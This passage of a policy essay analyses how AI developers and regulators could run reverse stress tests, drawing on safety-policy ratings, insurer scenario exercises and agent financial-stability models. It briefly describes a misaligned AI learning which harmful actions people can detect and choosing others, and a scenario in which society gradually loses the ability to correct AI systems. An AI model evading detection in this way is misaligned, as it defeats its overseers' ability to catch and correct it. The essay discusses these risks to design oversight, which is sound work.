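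The scores on risk tolerance are the most relevant to where a test should start. Stelling and colleagues wanted each company to say how much harm it would accept and with what probability, and every company scored below 25%. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody had yet identified, which is a main purpose of a backward search.

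The grades cover only written promises, so a careful company with a short policy would score badly. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had also led the work on the risk management framework used as the standard. But anyone can check the main complaint by reading the policies, which use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" even in commitments to pause development. SB 53 may make this worse, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to keep them vague.

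The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine companies for its Summer 2026 index. The grades covered six areas and were based on 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. On safety frameworks alone, Google DeepMind also got a C, and the other four did somewhat better: Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

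The index covers frameworks under the same four headings as the study by Stelling and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent. Many of their findings still match, including the lack of measurable thresholds and the shortage of independent audits. The institute also wants OpenAI's leaders to give up their power to overrule the internal group that advises on safeguards. As long as the executives responsible for the business can reject that group's advice, a public-harm endpoint may have little effect on what the company does.

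### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured their own risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's policy has the best-known clause of this kind, under which the company may adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). Its conditions for doing so include announcing the change publicly and keeping its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

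On its face, the reasoning is about public harm. If attackers can already use an equally capable model with no safeguards, OpenAI's safeguards may not prevent many attacks. But the safeguards still cost money, and the monitoring OpenAI introduced in 2026 adds about 20% to the computing it needs.

When two developers each count only the risk that withdrawing their own model would remove, they can leave most of the total uncounted. Suppose the first unprotected model raises the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack by 2 percentage points, and a second raises it by only another 0.2 because attackers already have the first. Once both are available, the total increase is 2.2 points. But each developer can correctly say that withdrawing its own model would reduce the risk by only 0.2 points if the other's stayed available. Those two reductions add up to 0.4 points, which leaves 1.8 points that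 neither developer takes responsibility for.

OpenAI's promise to stay ahead of the rival would slow this process but not stop it, because the least careful developer would still set the level that everyone else has to beat.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause unilaterally as dangers approached, and that some had made pausing depend on what their competitors did. It singled out version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as a retreat. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing down, but only if other well-resourced companies, including those in China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify.

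A company that pauses alone may lose its customers to a less careful one without making the public any safer. This argument against pausing is serious and could be right in a particular case. But it also makes the company's competitive position part of the decision about how much danger is acceptable, and the company itself judges whether its rivals force it to continue.

A rule that applied to every developer would weaken the excuse. A proposed second RAISE Act in New York would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit AI companies' computing power, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). If it kept the current act's scope, it would cover any frontier model developed, deployed or operating in New York, but not a rival's model outside the state.

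## Testing an AI developer from several endpoints

An auditor running a reverse stress test on an AI developer would have to estimate the odds of catastrophes that have never happened and decide whose losses to include. Two research proposals help with parts of this. One is a procedure for putting numbers on imagined disasters, and the other adapts banks' risk methods to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending payments or editing records.

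### Separating the storytellers from the underwriters

In 2024 the US Treasury asked insurers to imagine a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The bomb held 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of caesium-137, and the wind carried the contamination about 10 kilometres to the northeast. Each insurer had to estimate what it would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. Nobody had ever set off a bomb like this, so the insurers had no past claims on which to base their estimates.

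*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing the same for AI repeatedly. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe and sends it to underwriters, who judge risks for insurers. They estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much damage it would do. They also keep revising their estimates for disasters that have happened. The agency combines all of these into one estimate of the total risk, publishes it with the story, and then writes another story.

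In one example, a terrorist makes a nerve agent with a model's help and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars. About 5,000 people ride in those cars before the system closes. This much detail helps an underwriter, who can do very little with "AI-enabled terrorism" but can work out roughly who is on those trains and what their treatment would cost.

The mathematics sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. For each kind, the expected loss per year is

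> *λ* × *ξ*,

where *λ* is how many times a year it happens on average and *ξ* is the average damage. An analyst who relies on history will miss an imagined catastrophe unless she happens to think of it herself. If the chance of that is *π*, she will on average underestimate the expected loss by

> (1 − *π*) × *λ* × *ξ*.

Suppose an AI disaster would happen once every 200 years and do $400 billion of damage, so the expected loss is $2 billion a year. If an analyst has a 25% chance of thinking of this disaster, her estimate will be $1.5 billion a year too low on average.

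The model assumes that the underwriters' mistakes in estimating the damage cancel out on average. That is a generous assumption, because no real event ever corrects their estimates. If all the underwriters are too relaxed about AI, or all too frightened, writing more stories won't correct the shared error.

Keeping the writers and the underwriters apart is supposed to help with this. Someone who has just written a vivid story about the end of the world is probably not the best person to judge how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues worry that inflated estimates would lead a regulator to ban or delay a technology for no good reason. Underwriters who had no part in writing the story can read it sceptically and give it a very low probability.

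The separation should also protect unpopular scenarios, like the ones bank managers resisted before the financial crisis, because an underwriter who finds a scenario far-fetched can lower its probability but can't delete it.

Independence isn't enough by itself, though, because in the model it reduces false alarms only if the underwriters become more sceptical as the stories become more exaggerated. Carpenter and colleagues also consider underwriters who are as anxious as the writers, and in that case an analyst who never took part might do better. The danger is greatest in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute a bad one.

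An insurer, a non-profit or a government agency could run the exercise, and who runs it would probably affect whose harm it includes. In the Atlanta exercise, each insurer reported its own likely claims, so the total would not include the loss of an uninsured family's home. A government agency could ask for everyone's losses.

The procedure starts from a story rather than a set amount of harm, so it isn't quite a reverse stress test. But it would provide estimates of how plausible each scenario is and how much harm it does, which are the hardest things to get for a test with a public-harm endpoint. A developer could choose the level of harm first, ask the writers for stories that reach it, and rank the stories by the underwriters' probabilities.

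### From one company's agents to everyone's

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, begin with the kind of reverse stress test banks use, which works backward from "institutional failure". They think the method suits AI agents because nobody can list all the dangerous scenarios in advance. Both work in the Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity.

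One version of the reverse stress test starts from a number of irreversible events. In a simulation with invented figures, a company's agents serve customers and can make large, irreversible transfers. Human reviewers check the riskiest actions, but even with as much review as the simulation allows, a catastrophic transfer goes through in about 0.066% of sessions. At a million sessions a year, that is about 660 transfers, typically of around $80,000 each. A limit of one in 1,000 sessions would allow 1,000 such transfers a year, even though it sounds strict.

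If the company would accept one such transfer every ten years, the chance per session can be at most one in 10 million, which is 6,600 times lower than review can achieve. The company therefore has to make the transfer impossible, for example by never giving the agents permission to make it.

Nagaraj and Lee go further and prove that no amount of review can replace prevention of irreversible harm if reviewers can't stop the action that causes it. That assumption already contains most of the conclusion. They acknowledge that review can partly replace prevention if reviewers can stop some of these actions. This is a real possibility, since banks already hold some large payments until a person approves them.

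They then consider agents at many companies that all run on the same model. Each agent does 0.15 units of harm in an ordinary period, and in the 3% of periods when the shared model fails, each does one unit more. The average harm per agent is 0.18 units across all periods and 0.75 in the worst 5%, however many agents there are. If the agents failed independently, their failures would average out across a large number of them. A failure of the shared model affects every agent at once, unlike a loss in the network of 44 banks, which had to spread from lender to lender.

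A shared model also attracts attackers. In one of their examples, an attacker who wants money targets the shared model once about 36 agents depend on it, while an attacker who mainly wants to cause disruption targets it once five do.

Companies have too little reason to prevent harm that falls outside them. In a simulation of 200 firms whose problems could spread to each other, expected harm was 39% lower when every firm had to take the precautions that were best for the whole group than when each chose its own. When firms chose for themselves, those that endangered the most others fell furthest short of the precautions that were best for the group. Meetings between the firms wouldn't have helped, because each firm's best choice was the same whatever the others did. Reducing the harm would take a rule or fewer connections between the firms.

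In this framework, the company that uses the agents chooses which harms to include. A hospital might include harm to patients, while a bank might include only its own financial losses, leaked data and broken rules. The heads of finance, privacy and compliance would set the ordinary limits, and the board, the lawyers or a regulator would set the absolute ones. The public's losses are therefore included only if the company or a regulator adds them. For a model that many companies share, Nagaraj and Lee argue for supervising the provider directly, because no single customer can make the model safe.

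### Five outcomes for an imaginary developer

The following example is invented, including all the numbers. A developer with $50 billion in assets sells AI agents to hospitals, payment companies and government offices. It wants to know which endpoints would lead it to each of these outcomes:

1. Its funding collapses. A rival releases a cheaper model, investors pull out, and the company closes over six months while its customers move to competitors.
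2. A thief copies its model's weights. Two years later, a terrorist group uses the copy to help make a weapon that kills 4,000 people, and nobody ever finds out which model the group used.
3. A faulty update makes its agents delete staff access records at 400 hospitals and several payment companies. Services stop for three days, 70 patients die, and the developer pays out $3 billion.
4. Over 15 years, offices and businesses hand more and more decisions to AI systems, and the people who used to make those decisions retire. Eventually nobody can overrule or replace the systems without cutting off food and medicine. The developer's revenue rises every year.
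5. Humanity dies out because of something its model did.

The next table compares four endpoints. The company endpoint is insolvency. The legal endpoint is California's definition of catastrophe, which covers only single incidents and certain kinds of behaviour. The third endpoint extends the UK's test of recoverability to everybody. The fourth is an intermediate endpoint, the theft of the model's weights.

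| Outcome | Insolvency | California's definition | Irrecoverable harm to anyone | Theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding collapses | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it, if customers have time to switch | Misses it |
| Stolen weights help to kill 4,000 | Misses it, because nobody sends the developer a bill | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Faulty agents disable hospitals and payments | Misses it, because the developer can pay | Probably misses it, because an accidental deletion isn't on the list | Catches it | Misses it |
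| Society can no longer correct AI systems | Misses it, because revenue rises | Misses it, because there is no single incident | Catches it, but only for society as a whole | Misses it |
| Extinction | Catches it on paper | Catches it, if the model did something on the list | Catches it | Catches it only if a stolen copy was involved |

In the case of the stolen weights, nobody can trace the weapon to the developer. That would matter a great deal in court, but not in a test that starts from the deaths, because the test assumes that the model contributed. This is one of the better reasons to run such a test, since it lets a developer prepare for harm that no court would ever make it pay for.

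Two of the endpoints narrowly miss the faulty update. A threshold of 50 deaths without California's list of behaviours would catch it. A test that started from a loss of market confidence might catch it too, as it might have caught CrowdStrike's faulty update.

The gradual loss of control is the hardest to catch. A developer that checked recoverability one customer at a time would miss it, because each office is happy with a cheaper service and could go back to hiring people. The loss becomes irrecoverable only when nearly every office has made the same choice and there is nobody left to hire. The storytelling procedure doesn't help much either, because Carpenter and colleagues deliberately leave out risks that build up slowly and model only sudden losses.

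Once a year, a public service could try to run for a week without its AI systems, and the first failed drill might work as a different intermediate endpoint here. A hospital that passes the drill in 2027 and fails it in 2031 has lost an ability that it could probably still rebuild. Drills cost money and annoy the people involved, so a service that saw no immediate danger would be tempted to drop them.

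### Including an outcome is not the same as finding it

If the developer starts from irrecoverable harm, it might never get to the four outcomes in the table that hurt the public, even though this endpoint looks like the best one because it catches all four. The most plausible way for this developer to do irrecoverable harm is probably something like one patient's death after bad advice from an agent, so the developer would find that scenario and work on it first. California's threshold has the same problem on a larger scale, because there are usually more plausible ways to kill 51 people than to kill everyone.

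A broader endpoint therefore isn't always better. The developer would do better to run separate searches starting from one death, 50 deaths, several thousand deaths, extinction, and the loss of society's ability to correct AI systems. It would also need a search starting from its own insolvency, which is still worth preventing. Six searches are a lot of work, though they would use much of the same information about the company's systems.

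Extinction is the clearest example of why the searches have to be separate. A test that starts from insolvency includes extinction, since extinction would end the company too, but it can't distinguish extinction from any other bankruptcy. The company can't be more than bankrupt, which is also why the last column of the earlier $50 billion example stopped rising.

Suppose the developer has a 4% chance of running out of money next year and a 0.02% chance of causing human extinction. It has $100 million to spend on one of two projects.

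| | Chance of running out of money | Chance of extinction | Chance that the company fails | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4% | 0.02% | 4.02% | |
| Arrange an emergency credit line | 3% | 0.02% | 3.02% | 0 |
| Fund safety research | 4% | 0.01% | 4.01% | 800,000 |

The credit line is 100 times better when judged by the company's survival. The last column is a reduction of 0.01 percentage points multiplied by 8 billion people. Even if the research were a thousandth as effective as the developer thought, it would still prevent 800 expected deaths.

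A search that starts from extinction doesn't require the developer to compare extinction with bankruptcy, because every scenario in it ends in extinction and the developer only has to ask which is the most plausible. The developer does have to compare them when it divides its budget among endpoints. The model used by Carpenter and colleagues works only if the average loss is finite, so it can't treat extinction as an infinite loss, as some people would. They also warn that if a regulator assigned an infinite loss to one imagined event, that event could outweigh any benefit AI might have. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today is enough to rank extinction far above bankruptcy, so the ranking doesn't depend on the disputed question of how much to count people who might have been born later.

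The probabilities are a bigger weakness. Nobody knows whether the 0.02% should be 2% or 0.00002%, and a safety team free to choose the figure could justify almost any project. Independent underwriters would make that harder, but they would have no past extinctions to learn from, so their figure would mostly be a check on wishful thinking and special pleading.

### Tracing the hospital failure back

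Once the developer has an outcome, it has to work out what it could have done differently. Carpenter and colleagues want at least some of the stories to include an earlier turning point, where a different action would have averted the catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that traces risks in both directions, forward from an AI system's features and backward from the harm to society.

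The faulty update is a good case for tracing backward, because each step depends on a fairly ordinary decision.

| What had to happen | What would have prevented it | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Patients died because staff couldn't see their prescriptions | An offline copy that staff had practised using | The hospitals, though the developer could require it in contracts |
| Agents deleted the staff's access records | No permission to delete them | The developer and the hospitals |
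| The update reached 400 hospitals within an hour | Sending it to a few hospitals first | The developer |
| The developer's tests missed the fault | Testing on realistic copies of hospital systems | The developer |
| The developer cut testing short to match a rival's launch | Letting safety staff delay a release | The developer |

Suppose the developer sends each update to four hospitals and waits a day before sending it to the rest. If the fault appears within that day 90% of the time, the expected number of hospitals affected falls from 400 to about 44. Most of those 44 come from the 10% of cases in which the fault doesn't appear in time and every hospital gets the update. A fault that appeared only when the agents closed the accounts at the end of the month would reach all 400 hospitals every time.

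Removing the permission to delete records works no matter how long the fault stays hidden. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, reducing the share of agents exposed to a shared failure has the same effect on irreversible harm as blocking the destructive action. Exposing a tenth of the agents and blocking nothing reduces the extra danger as much as exposing all of them and blocking 90% of it. If the developer exposed a tenth and also blocked 90%, 1% of that danger would remain.

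Releasing updates slowly would also delay security fixes, and withholding the permission to delete records would leave hospital staff to remove former employees' access by hand. These drawbacks seem small compared with 70 deaths. But a developer that started from insolvency would have had no reason to examine the permission, since it could afford the $3 billion.

### When it takes several developers

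Some outcomes will not appear in any one developer's test. Suppose three developers each run the AI systems for a third of a country's public services. Each developer asks whether the country could cope if that developer's systems had to be switched off. Each correctly answers yes, because the other two could take over within a few weeks.

Now suppose all three systems have the same dangerous flaw, perhaps because each developer trained its model partly on text written by the others' models. The government would have to switch off all three at once, leaving no backup, though each developer had counted on its rivals to provide one. In the European Central Bank's test, the banks' plans to sell loans had a similar weakness.

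Using different models would help, but it might not be enough. Nagaraj and Lee simulated agents with nothing in common except that they reacted to one another, and reacted more strongly when conditions were bad. Harm averaged 0.17 units overall but about 0.29 in the worst 5% of periods. Splitting the agents into separate groups reduced the gap only slowly. Nagaraj and Lee assumed the stronger reaction under stress and had not observed it in real agents. But traders sometimes behave like this in a panic, so a regulator should at least check whether agents do too.

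Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies acting alone can't deal with harms such as cascades of disinformation. He proposes a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel with rotating members would choose a set of scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and for plans that conflicted.

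In the three-developer example, the authority would have seen all three plans side by side and noticed that each relied on the other two. But the registry is mainly for responding to a crisis, and the panel would not necessarily choose scenarios by working backward from an endpoint. It could start from a harm to the public and ask what combination of failures at different companies would lead to it.

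Companies would have reasons to resist. Mengesha points out that the benefits of preparing are spread across society, while companies have to slow down or pay for spare capacity. A company that writes down exactly when it will act also loses room to bargain with regulators and competitors. He suggests rewarding good plans with access to public computing power or government contracts, and making companies post a bond that they lose if they don't act as promised.

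### Who should run the test?

A public body has a better claim than the developer to decide how much danger strangers should face, could look at all the developers together, and has no product to launch. The strongest argument against giving it the job is that it doesn't know enough. In the hospital example, the important facts were which permissions the agents had, how quickly updates went out, and why the developer had cut its testing short. An outside official might not think to ask about these. The developer's engineers would know about them, but they would also know which findings could delay the next release.

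A public body could choose the endpoints and search for failures that involve several developers. Each developer would work backward through its own systems and hand over its scenarios, including the facts behind them. Independent underwriters would estimate the probabilities, and the public body would combine the results. The European Central Bank already did part of this when it fixed the loss and let banks write the scenarios.

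The underwriters would need the developer's facts but not its opinions about how likely each scenario was. Otherwise the developer's optimism could still bias the estimates. This would be hard to enforce in practice, because a developer could present the facts in a way that made a scenario look unlikely.

A developer could also leave something out, so the public body would need the power to inspect the developer's systems, and it would need staff who could understand what they found. Governments may struggle to hire such people. The public body's ignorance is still the lesser problem, because inspections and better hiring can reduce it, while even an honest developer cannot find a failure that depends on its competitors' secrets.

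Carpenter and colleagues want the agency to publish its stories, but they recognise that malicious people could learn from them. They also raise the possibility that a misaligned AI system, one whose goals conflict with its developer's, could find out which harmful actions people were ready to detect and choose others. They therefore suggest keeping some stories private. Mengesha would restrict access to the response plans and perhaps leave the scenarios open to most people, but that seems too permissive for a scenario about making a weapon.

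California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activities, and a government that ran the test might also be reluctant to consider a disaster caused by its own army's AI systems. An independent panel could put that scenario on the list, if the government had no power to remove it.

A national body also has little power over developers in other countries, so agreeing on an endpoint may be easier than getting access. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, define an AI catastrophe as one that could be expected to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. They say this is consistent with both California's law and the most severe level in China's plan for natural disasters. American and Chinese officials could therefore start from roughly the same amount of harm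 without negotiating a new definition. But each side would know much less about the other country's developers than about its own. For a failure that involved both countries' developers, each would have to assume that the foreign systems had failed without being able to work out how.
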